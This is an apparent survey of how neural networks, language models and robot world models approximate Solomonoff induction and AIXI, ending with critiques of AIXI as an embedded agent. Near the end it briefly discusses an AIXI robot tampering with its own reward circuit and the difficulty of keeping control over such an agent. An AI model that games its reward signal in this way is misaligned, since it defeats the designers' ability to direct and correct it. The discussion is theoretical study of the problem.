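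Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the program receives no reward until it finishes. In 2002, planning programs that searched through moves tended to fail above 15 disks, even when their designers gave them only the instructions they needed. OOPS had more than 70 instructions, most of them irrelevant to the puzzle. After practising on a simpler task, it learned to solve the puzzle for up to 30 disks. The 30-disk solution takes more than a billion moves.

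It could do this because the solution is a short recursive program: move n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. No context tree of practical size could represent that rule. But the puzzle has no noise to slow the search, and a computer can easily check whether a program has solved it.

### From simulated games to a robot

The games include some of the difficulties a robot faces, such as noisy sensors, places that look alike and information that takes effort to obtain. The experiments show that one agent can learn to handle all of these without being given a model of the game, and that it can average exactly over a very large class of models.

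These experiments are much less informative about speed and experience. The quickest decisions took a tenth of a second on 2010 hardware, but a controller that runs a hundred times a second has only a hundredth of a second for each decision. Faster computers would help with decision speed but would not shorten the learning, because a physical robot cannot gather experience faster than real time. At one action a second, the five million cycles of Kuhn poker would take 58 days.

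Mistakes also matter more for a robot. The theoretical argument that MC-AIXI-CTW approaches the best long-run reward assumes that no mistake is permanent. In Tiger, an agent that opens the wrong door loses 100 points and keeps playing, but a robot that explores at random at the top of a staircase may fall and be too damaged to continue.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses another problem with acting on an approximate predictor. A planner compares forecasts for many possible actions and takes the most promising. Where the training data are sparse, some forecasts will be too optimistic by chance, and the planner tends to choose those actions. A robot that has never crossed a wet floor might choose a route across one because its model happens to predict a quick trip.

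Suwandi bounds the error in the predicted value of a plan, with total reward scaled to between 0 and 1, by

δ + √( (ln 2) · c · η / 2 ).

Here η is the predictor's excess log loss in training, and δ is the probability that the plan leads to a situation more than c times as common under the plan as in training. With η = 0.01, c = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.24. Reducing η a hundredfold lowers the bound to about 0.07, but further training on the same kind of data cannot bring it below 0.05. The bound also assumes that the robot's world behaves like its training environments, which a simulator can only partly ensure.

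## Experiments with neural networks as general predictors

The designers of context trees and program searches wrote out their hypotheses first, then looked for a fast way to use them. Engineers can instead train a neural network to predict each next symbol in data from many sources. The network learns to average over the sources without anyone writing out the average. On small problems, such networks have matched exact mixtures. It is much harder to tell how close they come to Solomonoff induction, because nobody can calculate its forecasts.

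### Why log loss produces a mixture

Suppose each round of training picks a source ν with probability w(ν), lets it generate a stream x, and adjusts the network to lower its log loss on that stream. Over many rounds, the streams follow ξ, the mixture of the sources with weights w(ν). If the network gives each stream a probability ρ(x), then

average of −log₂ ρ(x) = average of −log₂ ξ(x) + average of log₂ ( ξ(x) / ρ(x) ),

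where all the averages are over streams drawn from ξ. The first term on the right is the entropy of the mixture, which training cannot change. The second is the KL divergence between ξ and ρ, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The predictor with the lowest possible loss is therefore the mixture itself.

In the bump-sensor example, "repeat 01" has 32 times the weight of "0101, then all 1s". If the training streams are sampled from these two programs in proportion to their weights, the bit after the opening 0101 is a 0 in 32 out of every 33 streams on average. A network that gives a 1 a probability of 1/2 at this point has an average loss of 1 bit. The average loss is 0.30 bits with a probability of 1/1000, and 0.20 bits with the correct value of 1/33. Training therefore pushes the network towards 1/33, even though it never receives the programs or their lengths.

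The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new stream through its internal activations, which depend on the readings so far. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of studies based on this idea. It calls such a network an amortised Bayesian predictor, because the compute-heavy averaging happens once, during training, and each forecast then takes a single pass through the network.

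The derivation assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds the best weights, and that later streams come from the same mix of sources. It shows what a perfectly trained network would predict, but not how the network would compute those predictions, which might even involve a learned optimiser.

### Comparisons with exact mixtures

Researchers have tested the derivation on sources simple enough for a computer to calculate the exact mixture. Most of these tests use LSTMs and transformers. An LSTM processes one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes, while a transformer uses all the earlier symbols in a fixed-length window.

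Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on flips of coins with different biases. According to Genewein and colleagues, the networks' forecasts matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor, and the researchers could match the networks' internal states to that predictor's counts of heads and tails. A later study used coins whose bias changed at unannounced moments. Partition tree weighting gives the exact mixture for this problem, and the networks' total loss over 256 flips differed from that of partition tree weighting by about 0.01 bits. Networks trained on one pattern of switching times did worse on another, as an exact predictor with the wrong prior would.

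*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) tested neural networks on data generated by random context trees up to 24 bits deep. The context tree weighting (CTW) algorithm gives the best possible forecasts for such data. The networks were LSTMs, transformers, plain recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, each trained in three sizes. On 6,000 new streams of 256 bits, the largest transformer matched CTW and the largest LSTM came close. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst.

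The agreement ended on longer streams. On streams of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs got gradually worse and the transformers failed badly, probably because the transformers had never seen the position codes for later bits. CTW works equally well at any length. A robot that takes a hundred readings a second reaches 256 readings in under three seconds and 1,024 in about ten.

No exact mixture is available for comparison with a large language model, but researchers can test for properties that any Bayesian predictor must have. One is that its current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by how likely it considers each outcome. For example, after two heads in three flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 3/5. Another head would raise this to 4/6 and a tail would lower it to 3/6, but the weighted average is still 3/5. Falck and colleagues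 found that leading language models systematically violate this property. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory describes only a perfectly trained network, so the violations indicate how far real models fall short of that ideal. This is a fair defence of the derivation, but it means that good results in small experiments may not carry over to language models.

### Training on random programs

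An engineer can sample from Solomonoff's prior by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording what it prints. Some programs would run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps and limited it to 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. A network trained perfectly on this output would reproduce a truncated version of Solomonoff's mixture without running every program for each forecast.

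The programs used seven instructions, which moved along a working tape, changed its contents, jumped, or printed one of 17 symbols. Most random programs do little of interest, but a simple model of which instructions tend to follow one another raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. In the ideal case without limits, such reweighting leaves the prior universal if the reweighting is computable, gives every finite program a positive probability, and gives any particular endless program a probability of zero. The reweighted prior is then the ordinary prior of some other universal machine.

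Nobody could calculate the exact mixture for these programs, so the researchers compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. They removed redundant instructions from the program that had generated each stream, and took minus the logarithm of the shortened program's prior probability. By dominance, the ideal predictor loses no more than this. Every network lost less than this bound, even though the networks had no access to the programs, and larger networks did better. But the bound is loose. For example, if a thousand programs of weight 2^(−40) all print the same stream, the ideal loss is about 30 bits. A network that lost 39 bits would be under the 40-bit bound but would lose 9 bits more than the ideal predictor.

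The researchers then tried the trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or doing arithmetic. The transformers became slightly more accurate. Networks retrained on programs that printed only two symbols also did better than random guessing on the context-tree data, where LSTMs gained most. These results support the idea that networks can learn reusable patterns from random programs, although random guessing is easy to beat.

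Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total. A program with a sampling probability of 2^(−40) would have about one chance in 17,000 of appearing even once. To predict its output, the network would have to generalise from more common programs. Li and Teng's bounds also guarantee little for such rare sources, even if the network is very close to the ideal on average.

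Another limit is the number of steps the network can take in one pass. The largest transformer had six layers, whereas a program could run for 1,000 steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that imitating a program directly would require about as many layers as steps, but networks can sometimes find shortcuts. For example, transformers can simulate T steps of a machine with a fixed number of states using layers that grow in number only with log T.

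Ruoss and colleagues showed that a single pass through a neural network can replace much of a chess engine's search. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to copy an engine's evaluations of about 530 million positions. The networks played strongly and solved difficult puzzles without searching ahead, though they did not fully match the engine. The training relied on a strong engine to supply the right answers, and no equivalent exists for Solomonoff induction.

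### Language models as compressors

A language model's training set is far broader than one generated by random programs on a small machine. Compression can measure how well the model's predictions carry over to other kinds of data.

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol, keeps a part proportional to the symbol's predicted probability. Three symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/64 wide. A number inside it identifies all three symbols and takes about 6 bits to write, which is also the predictor's total log loss on them. Over a whole file, the code is at most about 2 bits longer than the total log loss.

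Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied this to a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They split the data into 2,048-byte chunks, and the models started afresh with each one. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with figures collected by Genewein and colleagues.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
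|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG (designed for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
| FLAC (designed for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The abstract of the original paper gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. By either set of figures, Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed images and sound better than formats designed for them. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, did well on text but more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

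The last column includes the model in the compressed size. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the data. LZMA2, a standard method used by the program 7zip, reduces the unsplit text to 23.0 per cent of its original size. Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes more than LZMA2 on each gigabyte, so it would have to compress roughly 950 gigabytes of similar text to make up for the size of the model.

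Model size matters because Solomonoff's prior penalises long programs. Written out parameter by parameter, Chinchilla is a program of over a trillion bits, so the dominance bound allows the ideal predictor's total log loss to exceed Chinchilla's by up to that many bits. Chinchilla's success on images is evidence that it learned general patterns, but not that it found short programs.

There is a cheaper way to describe a large network. A sender and a receiver can start from the same untrained network and train identical copies as each piece of data arrives, so that they never have to send the parameters. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the resulting bound:

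K(data) ≤ total log loss during training + K(training algorithm).

If the training algorithm is short, a network of any size can be part of a short description. The description's total length includes the bits added by the network's poor predictions while it was still learning. The sender and receiver also both have to run the training, which would take a great deal of computation for a language model.

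Small networks and networks trained during compression do well even when the size of the model or program is counted. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that gzip compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the leading entry in a public benchmark, which uses neural networks, compresses it to 97. Both figures include the size of the program. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained small models on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio to find model sizes that compete with standard methods. According to Genewein and colleagues, models of up to 20 million parameters could beat those methods with their own size included, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. So far, only models with a billion parameters or more have compressed unfamiliar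 kinds of data.

A robot can use a large model only if it has enough memory to store the model and can run it fast enough. The results are also limited as evidence about sensor streams, because each image chunk was a single patch of 32 by 64 pixels and the models never had to use one patch to predict the next.

### Fitting a network to a single puzzle

CompressARC searches for a short description of the single problem it is given, without any training beforehand. Liao and Gu built it for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles (*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, 2025). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "move every object one cell to the right", and the solver must produce the missing half of another pair.

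The method works with a template for a program that prints the whole puzzle, including the answer:

1. Draw a set of random numbers, z.
2. Pass z through a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each colour in each cell.
3. Draw the colours at random from these probabilities.

The program can steer both random draws by storing seeds for the random number generator. The less likely a draw would be by chance, the longer its seed has to be. CompressARC therefore adjusts the network and the distribution of z to minimise

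KL divergence of z from standard random noise + log loss on the known cells.

The first term approximates the seed length for step 1, and the second approximates the seed length for step 3. The answer cells do not count towards the loss, so the network's output there is its guess. Finding the actual seeds would take exponential time, but CompressARC needs only their expected lengths.

In one puzzle, each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. By the end of training, 14 of the 18 components of z carried no information. The other four held details such as the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would describe the rule.

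CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters, solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network trained only on the examples in each puzzle solved 0.75 per cent. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on vast amounts of other data, scored 87.5 per cent in 2024 on a different set of the puzzles. A search through hand-written rules, which required no training, reached 40 per cent on a third set.

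Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge into the network's design. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and it has special operations for shifting shapes and extending lines. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, although the network never trained on them. They argue that the program has to contain the design only once, but needs new seeds for every puzzle.

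That argument does not cover the network's parameters, which CompressARC also fits again for each puzzle but leaves out of the loss. CompressARC therefore minimises the length of the seeds for a given network, not of the whole program. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take about 1.2 million bits, while eight 10-by-10 grids with ten possible colours take only about 2,700 bits to write out in full. The scores show that minimising seed length is useful, but not that the method finds anything close to the shortest program.

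This method is too slow for fast control, because a robot would collect 120,000 new readings during the 20 minutes of fitting. It might suit a robot that can stop and study an unfamiliar object.

### Claims of formal equivalence

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, go beyond these experiments and argue mathematically that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. They say this is the first formal connection between the two. For any string x, they build a program from the language model, a compressed code for x, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for generating what comes after x. They then build the model into the universal machine, so the model no longer adds to the program's length. They sum 2^(−length) over all seeds and call the result M̄(x).

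Their first theorem is that M̄(x) never exceeds M(x) and approaches it as the model's loss falls. The first part holds because M̄ includes only some of the programs in M. The second part does not follow from their argument. A lower loss shortens the code for x and so raises M̄(x), but M̄(x) could stop rising while still far below M(x).

The second theorem concerns the forecast after t symbols:

M̄(next symbol | x) ≈ t² / (4(t + 1)²) · P(next symbol | x),

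where P is the language model's own forecast. The fraction is the same for every symbol, so it disappears when the forecasts are rescaled to add up to 1, leaving P. That is to be expected, since Wan and Mei constructed M̄ from P. They also need M̄'s forecasts to be close to M's, but they assume this without proving it.

The 4 in the formula comes from an estimated coding overhead of 2 bits per symbol. If this were correct, the ratio of M̄ to M would shrink by a factor of about four with every symbol. An ordinary arithmetic coder adds only about 2 bits to the whole message, so this part of the argument can be repaired, but the unproved step would remain.

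The derivation applies to any predictor that gives a probability for each next symbol, not only to language models, because arithmetic coding needs nothing else. The same steps would make Laplace's rule of succession an approximation to Solomonoff induction, even though that rule never learns the bump sensor's alternating pattern. Building the model into the machine also faces Sterkenburg's objection that a suitable choice of machine makes any computable predictor count as an approximation.

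Wan and Mei also tested a method based on the theory. They gave a language model a few solved examples before a classification task, and it did better when they chose examples on which it had been less confident. This may be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence for the theory, since many accounts of learning predict that learners gain more from difficult examples than from easy ones.

*Understanding is Compression* (2024) concludes from the log-loss derivation that large models make it possible to bypass the incomputable prior. But the derivation shows only that a perfectly trained model would reproduce the mixture that generated its training data. For a language model, that mixture is the distribution of its training text, which need not resemble a universal prior.

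Genewein and colleagues more cautiously call large models "among the most practical" approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. They acknowledge that the gap remains large, that human data does not cover the output of every program, and that a transformer has a limited context window. They also divide a network's expected loss on a source μ into three parts: the entropy of μ, M's extra loss, and the KL divergence between M and the network. This division is correct on average over the sources in M, but it can be far off for a single rare source.

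### A bias towards simple functions

A network that has not seen enough data to learn the whole mixture might still favour simple patterns because of its structure. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite research by Mingard and others, who found that untrained networks with random parameters are biased towards simple functions.

A network with a single unit already shows the effect. Suppose a robot has two bump sensors, each coded as −1 or 1, and stops when

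b + w₁ · left + w₂ · right

is positive. There are 16 possible rules for when to stop. If b, w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the six rules that use at most one sensor have a total probability of 65 per cent. If all 16 rules were equally likely, it would be 37.5 per cent. Eight rules of the type "stop if both are pressed" or "stop if either is pressed" share the remaining 35 per cent. The unit cannot represent the other two, "stop if exactly one is pressed" and its opposite.

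This resembles the preference for short programs, but what counts as simple depends on the design. When the sensors are coded as −1 and 1, the two rules that ignore both sensors have a combined probability of 22 per cent. Coding them as 0 and 1 raises it to 55 per cent. The choice of coding affects the network's bias much as the choice of universal machine affects Solomonoff's prior. The bias may help explain why networks learn well from limited data, but it does not make them Solomonoff predictors. A network of fixed size gives many functions zero probability, so the bias provides no universal guarantee.

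### Outside the training data

The Bayesian argument gives no guarantee for data unlike the training data. For language models, it is hard even to say which data those are, because nobody has defined what counts as a separate source within internet text. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether these models succeed on new tasks because their training was broad enough to include something similar or because their structure helps them generalise.

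In the random-program experiments, the test programs had the same limits as the training programs, so the results do not show whether a network could predict a stream that takes more than 1,000 steps or 200 memory cells to produce. The networks also could not have learned from a pattern that repeats every 300 readings, because no training sequence was long enough to contain one full cycle. An engineer could give a network only the robot's latest 256 readings, but the network then could not use any reading older than about two and a half seconds.

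None of the compression or random-program tests required a network to act on its predictions. Suppose engineers train a network on records of a human operator who can see which of two corridors is blocked and always takes the clear one. In the records, turning left reliably indicates that the left corridor is clear. If the network then controls a robot and chooses left, it may treat its own choice as evidence that the left corridor is clear. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. They say avoiding it requires training in which the network acts and observes the results.

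## What physical robots run and what having a body changes

Most mobile robots track their position with a filter, which is a Bayesian calculation over a narrow class of hypotheses that an engineer chose by hand. Some research robots also use a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each possible action. A physical robot also faces a problem that doesn't arise in simulated games, because the chip that makes the predictions is part of the world it has to predict.

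### Kalman and particle filters

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and needs to know its distance from the wall. Its wheels slip, and its sonar, which times an echo, is noisy. A Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, represents the distance as a bell curve with a mean and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) and updates the curve in two steps.

1. **Predict.** The estimate starts at 2.0 m with a variance of 0.09. The robot drives 0.5 m forward, and wheel slip adds 0.07 to the variance. The estimate is now 1.5 m with a variance of 0.16.
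2. **Correct.** The sonar, whose errors have a variance of 0.04, reads 1.9 m. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

gain = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8

new estimate = 1.5 + 0.8 · (1.9 − 1.5) = 1.82 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) · 0.16 = 0.032

If the slip and sonar errors follow bell curves with these variances, the result is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. Before the reading arrives, the filter also forecasts it, using a bell curve centred on 1.5 m with a variance of 0.20. The filter is therefore a mixture predictor whose hypotheses are all the possible distances. The update takes about ten arithmetic operations, so it easily fits into the ten milliseconds that a fast controller allows.

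The filter is fast because its hypothesis class is so narrow. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot and the sonar reads 0.6 m. The estimated distance to the wall drops to 0.78 m, and its variance is again 0.032, because the variance formula does not include the reading. Under every hypothesis in the class, the sound reflects off the wall. A check that discards readings more than three standard deviations from the forecast would keep this one, which is only two away. An engineer can add a hypothesis about people in the way, but only after anticipating the problem.

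A particle filter can represent beliefs that a single bell curve cannot, such as a belief that a robot is probably in one of two separate places. It keeps a large set of guesses, called particles, and treats the share of particles in each place as the probability that the robot is there. For example, a robot might be in a corridor with ten sections, two of which contain identical doors. Its door sensor reports a door 90 per cent of the time in those two sections and 10 per cent of the time elsewhere. The filter starts with 100 particles in each section. When the sensor reports a door, the filter gives particles in the door sections a weight of 0.9 and the rest a weight of 0.1, then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to the weights. About 346 land in each door section and about 38 in each of the other eight.

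The particles are a sample, so the update is only approximately Bayesian. If someone carries the robot to a place where the filter has no particles, the filter cannot recover unless it adds particles at random. The universal mixture does not have this problem, because a program keeps its weight as long as it matches the record.

### Learned world models on robot arms

A filter needs a formula for how the world changes, and nobody can write one for every object a robot's gripper might touch. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, mainly on video, to predict these changes. Its encoder, which has a billion parameters, turns a picture into a grid of numbers. The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the numbers for hidden parts of each clip. A second part, V-JEPA 2-AC, has 300 million parameters and learned from less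 than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka, a common laboratory robot arm. Given the current picture and a proposed movement of the gripper, it predicts the grid for the picture a quarter of a second later.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished result. The robot then plans each movement as follows:

1. It draws 800 movements at random.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each one.
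3. The planner keeps the movements whose outcomes are closest to the goal photograph and draws 800 more that resemble them.
4. After ten rounds, the arm makes the movement at the centre of the final group. The camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

On one graphics card, this takes 16 seconds per movement, or about two milliseconds per prediction. A controller that runs a hundred times a second would complete 1,600 cycles in those 16 seconds. A simpler, faster controller turns each planned movement into motor commands, and the planner sends the next movement only after the arm has finished the current one.

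Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. It picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with the box in 65 per cent. For these longer tasks, the robot also received two photographs of intermediate stages. The researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

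When the robot planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, it took four minutes per movement, even with a tenth as many samples, and never completed the pick-and-place task.

The V-JEPA 2-AC planner needed the intermediate photographs. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), it received only the final photograph and failed all 100 pick-and-place trials. To pick up a cup, the gripper first has to move away from its position in the goal photograph, so a useful first movement can make the scene look less like the goal. The researchers added a second world model, which predicts further ahead in larger steps, to choose an intermediate state for the original planner to aim for. The arm then succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with the cup and 60 per cent with the box.

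In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead made the predictor larger, with up to 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given one photograph of the goal, the largest model grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent and completed pick-and-place in 27 per cent. Planning took several seconds on multiple graphics cards.

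Other robots use models that map a camera picture and a written instruction to movements without planning through a world model. In the same tests, one such model, π0.5, completed pick-and-place in 53 per cent of trials but never lifted an object when instructed to. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. A planner with a world model compares predicted outcomes with a picture, so it does not depend on familiar instructions.

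DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model built at Nvidia, comes closer to real-time control. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained an existing video generator to produce the next stretch of video together with the movements that would bring it about. A simple version took 5.7 seconds per forecast. Faster chips, reusing earlier calculations and a new training method reduced this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven forecasts a second. Each forecast for a two-armed robot contains 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot can keep moving while the model calculates the next one.

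After training on about 500 hours of recordings from that robot, DreamZero completed an average of 62.2 per cent of the steps in familiar kinds of task and 39.5 per cent in unfamiliar ones, such as untying shoelaces. Ye and colleagues found that most failures began with a wrong video forecast, which the robot's movements then matched closely.

| System | Robot recordings in training | Time per plan | Test on a Franka arm | Full success |
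|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Under 62 hours | 16 seconds | Pick-and-place, three photographs | Cup 80%, box 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, retrained | About 130 hours | | Pick-and-place, one photograph | 0% |
| The same with a second world model | About 130 hours | | Pick-and-place, one photograph | Cup 70%, box 60% |
| RoboJEPA, largest model | 15,022 hours, some simulated | Several seconds | Pick-and-place, one photograph | 27% |
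| DreamZero | The public DROID collection | 0.15 seconds at best | 20 unfamiliar tasks, written instructions | 22.5% |

The tests used different objects, cameras and instructions, so the table does not rank the systems.

### How far these robots are from Solomonoff induction

The researchers present these systems as world models, not as approximations to Solomonoff induction. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA predict a single grid of numbers rather than probabilities, and their training minimises the absolute error in each number. Suppose one of those numbers will be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The prediction with the lowest average error is 1, so the forecast leaves out the 40 per cent chance of a 0. A network that minimises log loss would learn to output that probability. Neither the argument that training produces a Bayesian mixture nor the regret bound therefore applies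 to these two models. DreamZero starts each forecast from random noise, so it can produce several different futures, but that does not make its class of hypotheses universal.

No published work appears to describe a physical robot running an explicit approximation of Solomonoff induction or AIXI. Researchers have tested MC-AIXI-CTW and its successors in simulation, on small games and epidemic control. This conclusion is based on the main AIXI experiments and a handful of recent robot papers, not a systematic survey of robotics, so a small laboratory demonstration may exist.

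### What more computing would improve

Some of the robots' weaknesses clearly come from limited computing power. A planner that needs 16 seconds per movement cannot catch a falling cup, but a fast enough computer would remove the delay. In the theory of AIXI, the environment stays the same while the agent chooses an action, whereas a physical environment keeps changing while the robot calculates.

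More computing can also improve the predictions themselves. Zholus and colleagues measured how RoboJEPA's error falls as the amount of training computation, C, increases. They fitted the curve

error = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C),

where E, A, α and γ are constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger models to within about 0.0006 on recordings of a real robot. In simulation, the models learned to move the gripper after about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training. They could avoid obstacles after 10^21 to 10^22, and push an object towards a target only after about 10^22.

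But E, the error that remains no matter how long a model trains, is about 0.2 on the real recordings, and the largest models are already close to it. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied data. This value of E is specific to this type of network and these recordings, so a better predictor might learn more from the same data.

The training method matters too. When the models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, one with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion at reaching around an obstacle. Larger models were reliably better only when they were trained on sharper images and to predict ten steps ahead.

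Planning further ahead is difficult because errors accumulate as each prediction builds on the previous one, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible movements at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10^20 plans of twenty. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) separates the effect of prediction errors from the effect of the target's distance by replacing the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. On recordings from real robots, the learned model could guide a planner no further ahead than it could in simulation. Unlimited computing power would solve the search problem, but accurate predictions would still require enough data.

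### The anvil problem

Suppose engineers could build a robot that runs AIXI on a chip, with unlimited computing power and no delay. Critics argued in 2014 that this robot could still destroy itself. In their example, the designers reward the robot for scientific discoveries. It does so well that they let it choose its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its chip to see what happens.

Critics first argue that AIXI cannot represent itself. All its hypotheses are computable, but AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world in which a chip is running AIXI. The robot could study its chip in a mirror and learn what the chip is made of, but the robot would have no hypothesis in which the chip's calculations are its own choices.

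A truncated mixture cannot contain an exact simulation of itself either, however high its designers set the limits. It runs about 2^L programs for T steps each, so simulating the whole mixture takes far more than the T steps allowed to any one program.

The second point is that the robot might wrongly expect its readings to continue after the anvil lands. Every reading in its record arrived while the chip was working, so a program in which the readings stop when the chip breaks fits the record no better than one in which they continue. The critics argue that the program that stops also needs extra bits to describe the ending. M does include programs that stop printing, such as the 8-bit one in the bump-sensor example, so the critics go too far when they say that standard Solomonoff induction cannot consider such an ending at all. But the robot might still give these programs too little weight.

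For example, suppose the robot expects 1,000 units of future reward if it leaves the anvil alone, 1,001 if it drops the anvil and survives, and none if the readings stop. Dropping the anvil is worthwhile only if the probability of destruction is below 1 in 1,001. If it takes ten extra bits to describe the readings stopping, the odds against it are 1,024 to 1, so the robot drops the anvil. If it takes nine, the odds are 512 to 1 and the robot leaves it alone. The choice of universal machine could easily change that length by one bit.

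A defender of AIXI replied that the robot does not need the idea of its own death, because for its purposes the end of its readings is the same as a black picture and the lowest possible reward forever. A program can produce that stream, so AIXI already considers it. On this view, damage is another computable change in how observations follow from actions. If a fault at step 718 makes the right arm move whenever AIXI commands the left, AIXI can learn about the fault by watching its arms.

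The defender accepts that AIXI might drop the anvil before learning that doing so is dangerous, but says any learner, including a human, can make such a mistake. Designers could train the robot much as parents teach children, by giving it very low rewards whenever it comes close to danger.

A program that models the camera may not need extra bits to describe a switch to a black picture. If the robot has seen its picture go black when something covered the lens, a rule such as "no light, no picture" also applies to a crushed camera without extra bits. The critics' earlier objection that the switch takes extra bits to describe is true of a program that only lists the pictures.

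Rewards are harder to predict, because the robot cannot learn from the reward that follows its own destruction. More computing power will not change this. The designers can penalise near misses, but they must rely on the robot to generalise correctly from a dropped hammer that it survives to a dropped anvil that would destroy it.

The defender also concedes that AIXI could not understand a change that no program can describe. Memory loss might be such a change. If a knock erased the robot's record but left the chip running, the robot would act as AIXI does when it starts with an empty record. In general, no program can calculate those actions, so no hypothesis describes the change exactly.

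Another problem, reward tampering, could get worse with greater computing power. AIXI tries to maximise the reward signal it receives, which passes through a circuit in the robot's body. The critics expect AIXI to learn that it can get more reward by tampering with this circuit than by doing its job. The defender agrees that AIXI has no built-in aversion to tampering. He thinks early training could discourage it, but keeping control over long periods might be very hard.

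### A game that AIXItl cannot win

Other critics designed a game to show that a physical agent sometimes has to change its own program. It takes place in a simulated world of two cells and lasts five steps. The player is a robot in the left cell carrying goods worth $1, and a trader in the right cell carries goods worth $100. At the end, the player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell are carrying.

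The trader will exchange its goods for the player's, but only if it can be sure that the player will keep its side of the bargain. It cannot simulate a large program to find out, so it inspects the first eight registers of the player's memory. They must contain a simple program that waits, drops the player's goods and then waits again. A winning player does the following:

1. It moves to the right cell.
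2. It writes the required program into its registers, and the trader inspects them.
3. Both robots drop their goods.
4. The player picks up the $100 goods.
5. It returns to the left cell.

A short program written for this game can win it. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, cannot win even with unlimited computing power and repeated attempts, and neither can AIXI. Both choose only what goes into the output register, which controls the robot's movements. They cannot change the other registers, which hold their own program.

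AIXItl's guarantee of doing at least as well as its rivals assumes that a program affects the world only through its chosen actions. AIXItl could win if it ran outside the game and designed a program for the robot to run. The critics agree, but their point is that any real agent has to run on hardware inside the world. Connecting AIXItl's output to its own program would create a different agent, and the existing guarantees would not apply to it. The new agent might delete its model of the environment.

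In the real world, others may be able to detect how hard a robot is thinking, though few traders will inspect its registers. In the critics' second game, two agents can cooperate and earn 2 points each. The first agent can instead try to exploit the second and earn 3, but it needs a long calculation to find out how. If the second agent detects the first one's chip warming up, it refuses to cooperate and both earn 1. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action and has no way to pause, so its chip always warms up and it earns 1, whereas an agent that could decide not to calculate would earn 2.

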